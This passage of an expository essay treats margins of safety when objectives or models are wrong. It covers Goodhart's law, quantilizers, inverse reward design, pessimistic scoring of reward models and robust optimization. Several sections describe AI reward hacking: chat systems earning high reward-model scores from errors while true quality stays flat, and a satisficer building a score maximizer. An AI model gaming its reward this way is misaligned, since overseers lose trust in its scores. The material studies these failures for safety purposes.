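The buyer's estimates had the same form, but she knew that her errors followed a bell curve, so she could correct for the optimizer's curse by shrinkage. When the objective is wrong, often nobody knows how the errors are distributed, and the frequency of very large errors matters most.

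An error ξ is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) × P(ξ > x) goes to infinity for every positive t. Otherwise, the error is light-tailed. An error that follows a bell curve is light-tailed. It exceeds three standard deviations about once in 740 cases and six about once in a billion. Under a power law, which is heavy-tailed, doubling x might divide the chance by only eight, however large x already is.

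In a simple case, half the options are good and worth 1, and half are bad and worth 0. Each option's score is its worth plus an independent error. The table gives the chance that an option with a given score is good, for three kinds of error: a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a Laplace distribution (which has exponential tails) with a scale of 1, and a Student t distribution (which has heavy tails) with three degrees of freedom.

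| Score | Bell curve | Laplace | Student t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

A score of 10 means an error of 10 if the option is bad and 9 if it is good. Under the bell curve, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the option is almost certainly good. Under the Student t distribution, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely, so the score is weak evidence that the option is good. With t-distributed errors, the chance that the option is good peaks at 76%, at a score of about 2.3, then falls back toward the 50% expected from choosing at random. A buyer with such errors who raised her required score from 2 to 10, as a Graham-style discount might make her do, would end up with worse options.

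Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that these three patterns hold generally when true value has an upper limit and errors are independent of it. They also show that even normally distributed errors can be dangerous if bad options have the widest errors. If the standard deviation of the error is 2 for bad options and 1 for good ones, an option with a score of 2 is good 67% of the time, but one with a score of 4 is good only 14% of the time, so choosing the highest scores is much worse than choosing at random.

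### What the theorems assume

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top-scoring options, and most of their theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection becomes useless and strong when it becomes harmful. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponentially distributed, the law is weak, because the average goal value of the selected options rises to a plateau. If the goal and the errors both follow bell curves, the correlation also approaches zero, but extremely slowly, and the average goal value keeps rising.

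With power-law errors and the same evenly spread goal, Goodhart's law is strong. As selection gets tighter, the average goal first rises, then falls sharply back to the average for all options, losing everything that milder selection had gained. If the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. The measure remains an excellent guide when the goal does.

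They also give a rough limit for power-law errors. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal across all options, it may be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

For a correlation of 0.9 the limit is the top 48%, and for 0.99 it is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are calculated for the limiting case of very small errors, and they can be far too strict. In one of the paper's examples, where both goal and error follow power laws, this calculation puts the limit at about 1 in 256, but the harm begins only when someone selects about one option in 4 million.

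A high correlation between the measure and the goal can still be misleading. In a simple simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a site whose users come to prefer what they have already seen, an effect the site's measure underestimates. Across 100,000 versions of the recommendation algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while another version would have scored 56,539 on the goal.

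In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a common way of training AI chat systems. Developers first train a reward model, a program that learns from people's judgments to score responses. They then adjust the chat system to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. The penalty uses relative entropy, the same measure of distance used to penalize the opponent under the multiplier rule.

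The penalty on relative entropy provably fails when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose a response scores above x with probability 1/x³, so scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. If the system instead produces such scores 1% of the time, its average score rises by about 10 or more, at a relative entropy of about 0.15. If it aims for scores above 1 million, it needs them only once in 100,000 responses for the same gain, and the relative entropy drops to about 0.0003. If errors cause these scores, the system gets a much higher average score with almost no change in true quality. With normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 takes a relative entropy of at least 50. The multiplier rule also breaks down when losses are heavy-tailed, because its opponent can then make the expected loss arbitrarily large for almost no penalty.

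Kwa and colleagues also prove that true value rises without limit as the penalty is relaxed, if true value has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of it. For a decision-maker who instead accepts only options that score above a rising threshold, the theorem requires the errors to have thinner tails than an exponential distribution.

Whether errors are independent of true value matters as much as the tails of the distributions. In one counterexample, true value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The estimates are unbiased at every true value, yet among options that score above 6, those worth between −1 and 1 outnumber those worth more than 6 by over a million to one. As the required score rises, the average true value of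 the options that meet it returns to zero.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still rises without limit as selection gets stronger, however they are correlated. But they construct a case in which large errors go with low values of the goal, and stronger selection drives the goal toward zero, its minimum. Unexpectedly, the goal in that case falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so checking only the size of the largest errors isn't enough to tell how much selection is safe.

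Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. In earlier experiments, true quality sometimes fell when training pushed the score too far, so the researchers suspect that errors and quality are not independent in practice.

### Drawing from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, published in 2016, limits the harm without assuming anything about tails. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the method. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q.

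The guarantee has a short proof. Call the probability of action a under the trusted distribution γ(a), and its probability under the quantilizer Q(a). The quantilizer drops every action outside the top fraction and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q, so that they add up to one. (An action on the boundary keeps only part of its probability.) No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

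Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be a hidden cost, which the score leaves out and which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The expected hidden harm is thus at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds for every possible hidden harm, so nobody needs to know what the score omits. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected score. For example, taking the best of ten random draws from the trusted distribution also makes any action at most ten times as likely. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for a random draw from the top 10%.

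Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the average score from 1.75 to 2.67 but multiplies the limit on hidden cost by ten. The table shows the trade-off when actions from the trusted distribution have an average hidden cost of 0.01, in the same units as the score.

| Fraction q | Average score | Highest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
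| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The best guarantee comes from a fraction of about 3%. If ordinary actions did ten times as much hidden harm, the best fraction would be about 20%. The method therefore gives a definite margin only to someone who can estimate that harm.

A plain satisficer, which accepts any action with a high enough score, has no such guarantee. For example, an action that people would take once in a million times, and that does 1 million units of hidden harm, adds only 1 unit to the expected harm of the trusted distribution. If the action's score is high enough, a satisficer might choose it every time and do the full 1 million units of harm. A quantilizer with a fraction of 1% would take it at most once in 10,000 times, for an expected harm of at most 100 units. A satisficer might also build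 another program that maximizes the score, because that would be a good way to reach the required level. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people in the trusted distribution hardly ever would.

The guarantee is useful only if actions drawn from the trusted distribution rarely cause disasters. If they have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, drawing from the top 1% raises the chance to at most 1 in 100. But if they cause a disaster 1% of the time, the limit is 100%, which is no protection. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. Ten separate draws from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely, and a harmful plan might consist of ten individually harmless steps.

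Carey examines what happens if the score also omits benefits. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden cost of 100, so the average is zero. If the harmful half has the higher scores, a quantilizer that draws from the top 50% loses 100 on average. With no upper limit on hidden benefits, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and only imitating the trusted distribution is safe. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, either maximizing or imitating gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

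Carey's early experiments had mixed results. In three simulated tasks (driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball), programs that maximized a flawed score scored badly on the true one, and quantilizers did better. But quantilizers clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. The theorem's guarantee applied only to pinball, so the results don't follow the theory closely.

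### Treating the stated objective as evidence

A quantilizer takes the score as given and limits its influence. Another method asks what the person who wrote the score was trying to achieve. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, introduced this approach for programs that receive a reward function, a formula that scores their behavior. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states its main assumption: the designer chose a formula that produces nearly the best behavior in the environments she had in mind. With r* for the intended objective and r for the stated one, Bayes' rule gives

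P(r* | r) ∝ P(r | r*) × P(r*)

The first factor on the right is the chance that a designer who wanted r* would have written r, and the second is the prior probability of r*. The formula doesn't treat r as the truth, and many objectives may remain plausible in unfamiliar environments.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer had only clear weather in mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gave the car one point per minute saved. She may want only speed, or she may also want to deduct 10 points for driving fast on wet roads. Both objectives produce the same behavior in clear weather, so her formula is consistent with either. In rain, driving fast saves four minutes and driving slowly saves one. Fast driving is therefore worth 4 under the first objective and −6 under the second, while slow driving is worth 1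 under both. If the two objectives are equally likely, fast driving averages −1, so the car should drive slowly. Slow driving remains the better choice as long as the second objective has more than a 30% chance of being right.

This caution comes from maximizing expected utility, without a separate margin. It disappears in clear weather, where the stated formula is reliable. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the original experiments found fewer failures from flawed scores, and that a program can ask its designer about situations where it is uncertain. Designers can also write a separate formula for each environment and let the program combine them as evidence. But the program needs a prior over possible objectives. If that prior gives no weight to a penalty for wet roads, the program will be certain that no such penalty applies, and the car will drive fast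 in the rain.

### Scoring by a cautious lower estimate

A simpler rule, often called pessimism, reduces each option's score according to how uncertain it is:

cautious score = score − k × uncertainty

Of the buyer's two assets, the first has an estimate of 150 with an error of 20, and the second has an estimate of 135 with an error of 10. Their cautious scores are 130 and 125 at k = 1, so she prefers the first, but at k = 2 the scores are 110 and 115, so she prefers the second. The uncertainty is hard to measure, because an objective can be badly wrong about an option with no sign that its estimate is unreliable.

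Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use unfamiliarity as a sign of such errors. They train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. This network predicts poorly on responses unlike those it has seen, so the researchers subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward model's score. This reverses a technique from robotics and game playing, in which programs earn a bonus for exploring whatever they predict badly.

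### Tests on learned reward models

Researchers can measure Goodhart's law directly with best-of-N selection. A language model writes N responses to a question, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. Raising N makes selection stronger without changing either model. For questions with known answers, researchers can check whether accuracy keeps rising with the score.

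Yu and colleagues tested values of N up to 512 on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). They used a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and trained the second network only on GSM8K questions.

| Task | Reward model at its best N | Reward model at N = 512 | Reward model with caution at N = 512 | Caution alone at N = 512 |
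|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Stopping at the best N would have avoided the whole decline, but finding that point requires knowing the correct answers. Adding caution at N = 512 more than made up for the decline on GSM8K. It recovered about half of the decline on MATH-500 and about 60% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, giving caution 20% of the weight raised final accuracy only from 71.2% to 72.5%, while giving it 80% raised accuracy to 81.0%.

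The last column weakens the result as a test of pessimism. On two of the three tasks, the program did best when it ignored the reward model and returned the response that the second network scored as most typical. Much of the gain may therefore have come from giving less weight to a poor reward model, and the same amount of caution might waste the information in a good one.

Gui and colleagues found far fewer declines. In one experiment, another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generated 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none had a statistically clear decline in accuracy on either task. When one of them, Tulu, was given only the answers, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256 (95% interval: 3 to 9 points). When the researchers kept the usual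 format but masked the question, the decline was less than 1 point and might have been due to chance. This suggests that the answer-only format, and not just the missing information, caused the larger decline.

They also analyzed public data with 32 responses per question from four language models, covering 65 combinations of task and learned reward model. Declines were rare, and all of them occurred in coding tasks. But 32 responses are too few to reveal many dangers. If one response in 10,000 has an undeserved high score, a set of 32 includes one only about 0.3% of the time, compared with 5% for a set of 512 and 63% for a set of 10,000. In their simulations, even some heavy-tailed errors caused no decline with up to 512 responses, although in theory a decline must come eventually. Good results at one level of selection are therefore weak evidence about results at a much higher level.

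To decide where to stop, Gui and colleagues split the public data in half. On one half, they checked whether the top-ranked responses were worse than average and, if so, chose a limit on N. They then tested that limit on the other half. The check reliably predicted where a limit would help, but a simpler measure of how accurately the reward model ranks responses predicted this about equally well. The limit did about as well as a method that selects less sharply at every N. Unlike the cautious approach of Yu and colleagues, this kind of early stopping needs examples whose true quality is known, which are hardest to get when people use a substitute measure because they can't observe what they want.

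## What a margin gives up

Requiring a large discount makes the buyer turn down some good assets. We can calculate what this costs her in the running example when the price is 100, which is the average true value.

Under the as-if rule, she buys half the assets she sees and gains 11.3 on each purchase, or 5.64 per asset seen. Under Graham's one-third discount, she buys about one asset in 26. Her gain per purchase rises to 30.7, but her gain per asset seen falls to 1.18, so the discount gives up 79% of what the as-if rule earns. It gives up 68% at a price of 90 and 82% at a price of 110.

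These figures apply if her model is right. If every estimate is instead 30 points too high and she doesn't know it, the as-if rule earns only 3.2 per asset seen, while the discount earns 4.4.

### The best buffer equals the bias

Let b be the bias in her estimates and M the fixed buffer she adds to the price. The estimates have a standard deviation s of 28.3. An asset with an estimate X points above the average estimate is worth X/2 more than its price, on average. Averaging this over all the assets she buys, and counting zero for the rest, gives

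gain per asset seen = ½ × s × φ((M − b) / s) = 5.64 × e^(−(M − b)² / 1600)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The gain depends only on the distance between the buffer and the bias, so the best buffer equals the bias. An asset with an estimate exactly b points above the price breaks even on average. If she buys below that point, she makes purchases that lose money, and if she waits for higher estimates, she misses purchases that would have gained.

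| Buffer | Share of assets bought | Gain per purchase | Gain per asset seen | Gain per asset seen if estimates are 30 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.3 | 5.64 | 3.21 |
| 10 | 36% | 14.6 | 5.30 | 4.39 |
| 20 | 24% | 18.3 | 4.39 | 5.30 |
| 30 | 14% | 22.3 | 3.21 | 5.64 |
| 50 | 4% | 30.7 | 1.18 | 4.39 |

A buffer of M beats no buffer only if the bias exceeds M/2, because only then is the bias closer to M than to zero. Graham's 50-point buffer therefore helps only if her estimates are more than 25 points too high. If she thinks they are either unbiased or 30 points too high, the 50-point buffer beats the as-if rule only if she puts the chance of bias above 79%. For a 10-point buffer, a 22% chance is enough.

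The kind of error matters as well as its size. Suppose her estimates are unbiased but the true values average 80 instead of 100. The best buffer is again the size of the error, 20 points, but she can earn little because few of the assets are worth 100. Per asset seen, she loses 0.40 points with the as-if rule, earns 0.50 with a buffer of 20 and earns 0.13 with a buffer of 50. A buffer does prevent a loss here, but it earns her at most about half a point per asset, compared with the 4.5 points she gives up by using one when the model is right.

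### Why small margins are cheap

When the model is right, a buffer of 10 reduces her gain by only about 6%. She turns down 14% of the assets, but their estimates are between 100 and 110, and on average they are worth only about 2.5 points more than their price. Doubling the buffer roughly doubles both the number of assets she turns down and the average gain she misses on each, so the loss grows with the square of the buffer. It is less than 2% for a buffer of 5 and 22% for a buffer of 20. The increase slows for very large buffers because she has few good assets left to miss.

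The same rule explains why a gambler who halves her Kelly stake loses only about a quarter of her growth. It holds for any decision with a smooth peak, where small departures from the best choice barely change the result. But a decision-maker who is already too cautious loses more from the same margin than one who starts at the best choice. At a price of 90, an estimate of 80 is high enough to justify buying, so the as-if threshold of 90 is already 10 points too high. Raising it another 10 points reduces what the as-if rule earns by about 9%.

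The calculation also assumes that she can afford every asset that passes. Suppose she sees 1,000 assets but has money for only 39. If she buys the first 39 with estimates above 100, she gains about 440 in total. If she waits for estimates of 150, she gains about 1,200. The higher threshold nearly triples her gain, as long as she can leave the money idle while she waits, even though it would give up 79% of the gain if her funds were unlimited. It helps because it directs scarce money to the best assets, which she would want even if she trusted her model completely.

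Gains and losses must also matter equally to her. If a point of loss matters nine times as much to her as a point of gain, her best threshold is about 124, as calculated earlier. That buffer lowers her average profit by about 30%, but she gives up nothing by her own values. The errors must also follow a bell curve. With the heavy-tailed errors of the previous section, a higher threshold can even reduce the gain per purchase.

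### The price of robustness

Researchers in optimization call the value lost through such protection the "price of robustness", which is also the title of a 2004 paper by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim. In *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, Kurtz and van Parys (2026) credit that paper with showing that "budget" sets can somewhat reduce overcaution. A budget set limits how many of the uncertain numbers can go wrong together.

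Suppose a builder has ten bills to pay, and each is equally likely to come in 10 above or 10 below its estimate. To be certain of covering them all, she must keep 100 in reserve beyond the estimates. If the bills are independent, a reserve of 60 is enough about 99% of the time. Full protection costs two thirds more and helps only in the remaining 1% of cases. But if one cause, such as a rise in the price of steel, pushes every bill 10 above its estimate, the smaller reserve falls 40 short.

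A price is easier to judge if the buyer knows what she is getting for it. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, complain that work on worst-case methods usually reports expected cost and does not measure robustness at all. Their measure is worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the expected cost of a decision rises as the true distribution starts to move away from the model. For a small error of size ε,

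worst expected cost ≈ expected cost + g(ε) × S

where S is the sensitivity and g depends on how one measures the error. With relative entropy and similar measures, S is the standard deviation of the cost and g(ε) is the square root of ε. This fits the multiplier rule, which also penalizes widely spread payoffs.

It also explains why a small margin can improve robustness with little loss on average. Expected cost is at its minimum at the as-if choice, so a small step away barely raises it. Sensitivity is generally not at its minimum there, so the same step can lower it noticeably. In the running example, a buffer of 5 reduces the variance of the buyer's result per asset seen by about 8%, while her average gain falls by less than 2%.

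Gotoh and colleagues say that the cautious choice sometimes does better on average on new data, but this isn't guaranteed, and they expect any improvement to be small. Someone who allows for optimistic choices as well as worst-case ones can always improve average results on new data, but those results become more sensitive to errors. A decision-maker who adds a margin should therefore usually expect worse results on average.

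A decision-maker may be able to reduce what a margin of safety gives up by changing the problem. In the inventory example, contracts that let a shop return unsold stock reduce sensitivity directly and improve the trade-off. The shop can then hold extra stock without bearing the full cost of the leftovers.

### Replacing bus engines

*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) compares as-if and robust rules in a problem where the consequences of each choice build up over time. It uses economist John Rust's 1987 model, based on a maintenance manager named Harold Zurcher. Each month he either replaces a bus's engine at a fixed cost or carries out ordinary maintenance, which becomes more expensive as the engine's mileage grows. He does not know how quickly mileage will grow, so he estimates the rate from past records. The study used 4,292 monthly readings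 from 37 buses.

The robust rules are designed for the worst distribution of monthly mileage that is statistically consistent with the records at a chosen confidence level. At a level of zero, the robust rule is the same as the as-if rule. In the records, a bus covers more than 10,000 miles in 1.2% of months. Under the worst distribution for a bus with 75,000 miles on its engine, this share rises to 1.7% at a confidence level of 50% and 2.5% at 95%.

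A cautious manager in this model keeps old engines longer. Maintenance cost depends on the mileage at the start of the month, so if he expects heavy use, he has more reason to put off replacement. At 75,000 miles, he keeps the engine 25% of the time under the as-if rule and 43% of the time under the 95% rule.

When mileage follows the worst distribution at the 95% level, the as-if rule does about 14% worse than expected from its own estimates. This shortfall overstates the benefit of caution, because a robust rule would also do worse than those estimates under the same conditions. When the rules are compared directly, a robust rule built for the 50% level beats the as-if rule only if the actual distribution is beyond about the 20% level, and one built for the 95% level does so only beyond about the 50% level.

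These crossing points resemble the buyer's M/2 rule. Each confidence level corresponds to a value of relative entropy, whose square root is a natural measure of how far a distribution has moved. If monthly mileage falls into three categories, the 20% level is 57% as far from the estimates as the 50% level, and the 50% level is 48% as far as the 95% level. In both cases, the robust rule starts to help when the model is wrong by about half the error the rule allows for.

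The comparison so far assumes one set of records. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021) chose the degree of caution by trading off average results against variance, but Blesch and Eisenhauer point out that the 2021 paper considered only errors close to one set of estimates. Blesch and Eisenhauer instead took a grid of possible mileage distributions and drew 100 samples of 55 readings from each. They worked out what every rule would do with every sample and found that no rule was best across the whole grid.

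| How the results are combined | Best confidence level | Rank of the as-if rule among the rules compared |
|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum performance | 36% | last |
| Lowest maximum regret | 10% | second |
| Average, with all distributions equally likely | 0% (as-if) | first |

Even the most pessimistic criterion chose a level well below 95%. The study probably makes caution look somewhat more important than it was for the real depot, because the researchers raised the costs of maintenance and replacement above Rust's estimates. With the original estimates, most decisions depended on other signs of wear, and uncertainty about mileage hardly mattered. On the other hand, the robust rules allow for a different worst-case distribution at each mileage level, while the simulations used the same distribution at every level, so the rules protected against combinations of bad luck that could not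 occur in the simulations.

A simpler example from the same paper shows why the three criteria disagree. Someone draws 50 balls from an urn, putting each one back, and guesses the share of black balls in the urn. The as-if guess is the share in the sample, and the cautious guess moves it a tenth of the way toward 50%. The penalty is the square of the error. Compared with the as-if guess, the cautious guess has an average penalty about 17% lower if the true share is 40%, but about 70% higher if the true share is 10%. Across all possible true shares, its highest average penalty is 19% lower. If every share is equally likely, its average penalty is 6% higher.

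### When more caution protects less

The buyer in the running example gets some protection from each extra point of margin, but in some problems too large a margin makes even the bad outcomes worse. Kurtz and van Parys simulated a planner who must choose quantities of 50 items to meet a requirement as cheaply as possible, without knowing what the items will cost. They generated five data sets of 5,000 cost records each, used 80% of the records for planning and tested the plans on the rest. They combined each data set with five versions of the requirement, which gave 25 cases.

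The worst-case planner prepares for the set of all costs within a certain distance of the average, and her largest set contains 99% of the planning records. Her best trade-offs between average and worst results came from very small sets. Enlarging the set beyond about 17% of full size raised both her average cost and her highest cost in the tests.

The sets that worked well contained no planning records. With 50 uncertain costs, some are always far from average, so nearly every record is far from the center. The worst-case method's formal guarantee covers only costs inside the set, so it never applied to the cases where the method worked best. The method probably helped because it spread the planner's purchases over more items. That took only a little caution, and a guarantee that covered real cases would have required much more.

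The two researchers propose a method that does not commit to one size of error. For each possible size γ, they calculate a decision's adversarial regret,

A(x, γ) = (worst cost of decision x with errors up to γ) − (lowest worst cost of any decision with errors up to γ)

and choose the decision that keeps this shortfall as small as possible across all values of γ. An optional weight allows a larger shortfall when errors are larger.

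In the running example, suppose the bias is between 0 and 50. If the buyer prepares for the whole range, the worst-case rule gives her a buffer of 25, and she loses 32% of the possible gain if there is no bias. The unweighted version of the new method gives her a buffer of about 17, and she loses about 17% if there is no bias. At every size of error, her guaranteed gain is within 1 point of the best guarantee she could have if she knew that size in advance.

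In tests with normally distributed costs, the new method balanced average and worst results better than the other methods. When the items with high average costs also varied least, some versions of the method even had a lower average cost than the as-if plan. With heavy-tailed costs, the versions with the best averages had higher worst costs than most of the alternatives. All the data were simulated, and the researchers chose each method's settings after preliminary runs.

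They also examine two other ways to avoid overcaution. One is to minimize ordinary regret, but this can remove too much protection. In their example of placing a service hub near customers, the hub with the lowest maximum regret had a higher worst-case cost than the as-if hub at every size of error. The other is to set a target and limit how quickly results get worse as errors grow, which is a form of satisficing. Under common mathematical conditions, this always has a solution that a worst-case planner would also choose for some range of errors. A planner who sets a target instead of a range may therefore give up as much as a worst-case planner.

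### Starting from a better estimate

A wrong model can also make a worst-case rule too cautious by putting the center of the set of distributions in the wrong place. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025) explain in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* that the decision-maker must then widen the set until it includes the true distribution. The wider set also includes many unlikely distributions that are much worse than the true one, and one of these determines her decision.

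Suppose the buyer looks up the records of 1,000 past assets to find their average value. The true average is 100, but a clerical error has recorded one asset in five as worthless, so the average of the records is 80. A set centered on 80 needs a radius of 20 to include the true average. It therefore also extends down to 60, and the worst-case rule requires an estimate of 140. The median of the records is about 94. A set centered there needs a radius of only about 6, so it extends down to about 87, and the rule requires an estimate of about 113. The buyer gives up 63% of her possible gain with the threshold of 140 and about 10% with the threshold of 113.

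Dellaporta and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this idea. They make both the fitting of the model and the measure of distance between distributions less sensitive to outliers. In one of their examples, a fifth of the data are outliers. Under an older Bayesian method, a false distribution with too high an average is closer to the center of the set than the true distribution, so any set large enough to include the true distribution also includes the false one. Under the new method, the true distribution is closer, so a set can include it and leave out the false one.

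The new method was tested on the newsvendor problem, with only 20 observations of demand and 100 repetitions. It had a better trade-off between the average and the variance of costs than the older methods when up to 20% of the observations were outliers, but the older Bayesian methods did better when there were none. In another test, the demand distribution had two peaks but the model allowed only one. The new method did much better than the older Bayesian ones, but a method that used the data without any model had a lower average cost in most of the one-product tests, and did better on both average and variance with five products. The new method also takes more computing time.

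In the tests with outliers, the later demand contained none, so ignoring them was right. The buyer's median is likewise a good choice because the worthless assets were clerical errors. If one asset in five really had become worthless, the true average would be 80 and the median would make her overpay. Someone who wants to use a smaller margin by discounting strange data first needs a reason to think the data are mistakes.

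### Learning more slowly

Caution about the quality of evidence also has a drawback. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) study someone who must decide which of two possibilities is true, starting with no preference for either. She receives n signals that point toward one or the other, but doesn't know how reliable they are. She chooses a rule for forming beliefs that minimizes her maximum regret compared with someone who sees the same signals and knows their reliability.

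With a single signal, she should become certain if it is perfectly reliable and stay at 50% if it is worthless, so she minimizes the larger possible error by moving to 75%. The three economists chose regret because a maxmin learner, like the robot with the unreliable sonar, would ignore her signals altogether.

As signals accumulate, the error of a learner who knows their reliability shrinks exponentially in n. The error of the cautious learner shrinks only at the rate

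e^(−C√n)

where C is a constant. To halve her error ten times instead of once, the first learner needs about ten times as many signals, while the cautious learner needs about a hundred times as many. With a large enough sample, she always draws a weaker conclusion than the evidence supports.

She does eventually find the truth if the signals are even slightly informative and their reliability stays fixed. This is an improvement on the maxmin buyer, who still required an estimate of 120 after fifty assets had averaged 100. But she learns slowly because she guards against a worst case in which each signal's reliability shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, at a rate of 1/√n, so that she never has enough evidence to settle the question. That fear could be reasonable if an opponent controls the data, but it is much less so for someone taking more readings from the same instrument, who gains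 little by learning more slowly.

### Losses that nobody records

A buyer's accounts show her bad purchases but not the good ones she declined. Suppose she sees 1,000 assets, each priced at 100, and her model is right. About 500 are worth more than their price. Under the as-if rule, she buys 375 of these and 125 that are worth less than their price. Her accounts show the 125 bad purchases, which lose about 1,170 in total.

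Under Graham's discount she makes about 39 purchases, and on average fewer than one of them loses money. Her accounts now show a 98% success rate and an average gain nearly three times as high, but they leave out the roughly 460 good assets she turned down. Her total gain is about 1,180 instead of 5,640, so she gives up about 4,460 in profit, much more than the losses she avoids. If her employer judges her by her bad purchases or by her average gain per purchase, she has a good reason to be too cautious.

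Making fewer purchases also gives her less evidence about whether she needs the margin. Suppose her estimates are 5 points too high, which makes her purchases worth, on average, 2.5 points less than she expects. With 500 purchases, this gap is about four times its standard error and hard to miss. With 39, it is about equal to its standard error and could easily be due to chance. She would learn more by tracking the assets she declined. That is easy with a listed share, whose later price anyone can look up, but a lender may never find out what a business would have earned with the loan she refused.

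An investor's records tend to make a large margin look better than it is, while a builder's tend to make one look like waste. The bill for a bridge includes the extra steel, but the records don't show the collapse that the steel prevented.

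## Which way a margin should point and how large it should be

A buyer who doubts her estimates can decline to buy, so for her caution means doing less. Other decision-makers have no neutral option. A central bank that leaves interest rates alone while prices rise has still chosen a policy, which may do more damage than raising rates. Such a decision-maker has to work out which direction is safe before she can ask how large a margin should be.

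### When the effect of acting is uncertain

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered a policymaker who doesn't know exactly how strongly her policy works. Suppose a central bank wants to close a gap of 10 between inflation and its target. One unit of policy closes b units of the gap, where b has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The bank wants the average square of the remaining gap to be as small as possible. If it applies x units of policy, this average is

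(10 − x)² + 0.25x²

The as-if rule recommends 10 units, which makes the first term zero, but the second term, the variance that the policy creates, is 25. The sum is smallest at x = 10/1.25 = 8, where it is 20. The bank should therefore do 80% of what it would do if it were certain of the effect.

This caution arises only when the effect of acting is uncertain. An unpredictable shock to the economy adds the same amount to the average loss whatever the bank does, so the best action is still 8.

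*The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000) explains that a weaker policy complicates the result. The table keeps the standard deviation of b at 0.5 and changes its mean.

| Mean effect per unit | Action under the as-if rule | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 8 |

As the policy gets weaker, the bank at first has to use more of it. Once the mean effect is smaller than its standard deviation, the bank should use less, because the policy is too likely to widen the gap.

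*The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2023) reports that central banks often respond to uncertainty by doing less or moving gradually. It cites work by Sack in which allowing for uncertain effects explained much of the gap between actual American interest rates and the rates that were otherwise optimal in his model. But it also cites a study of Australia in which uncertainty could make the best policy either more or less active, depending on which part of the model was uncertain.

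### When the effect of waiting is uncertain

Now suppose the bank knows exactly what its policy does but not how persistent inflation is. It can remove x points of the gap at a cost of x². Whatever remains is then multiplied by an unknown factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of s. The average loss is

x² + (1 + s²) × (10 − x)²

The best action is 5 if s is 0, about 5.6 if s is 0.5, and about 6.7 if s is 1. The unknown number now multiplies the gap that the bank leaves open, so acting reduces the variance instead of adding to it.

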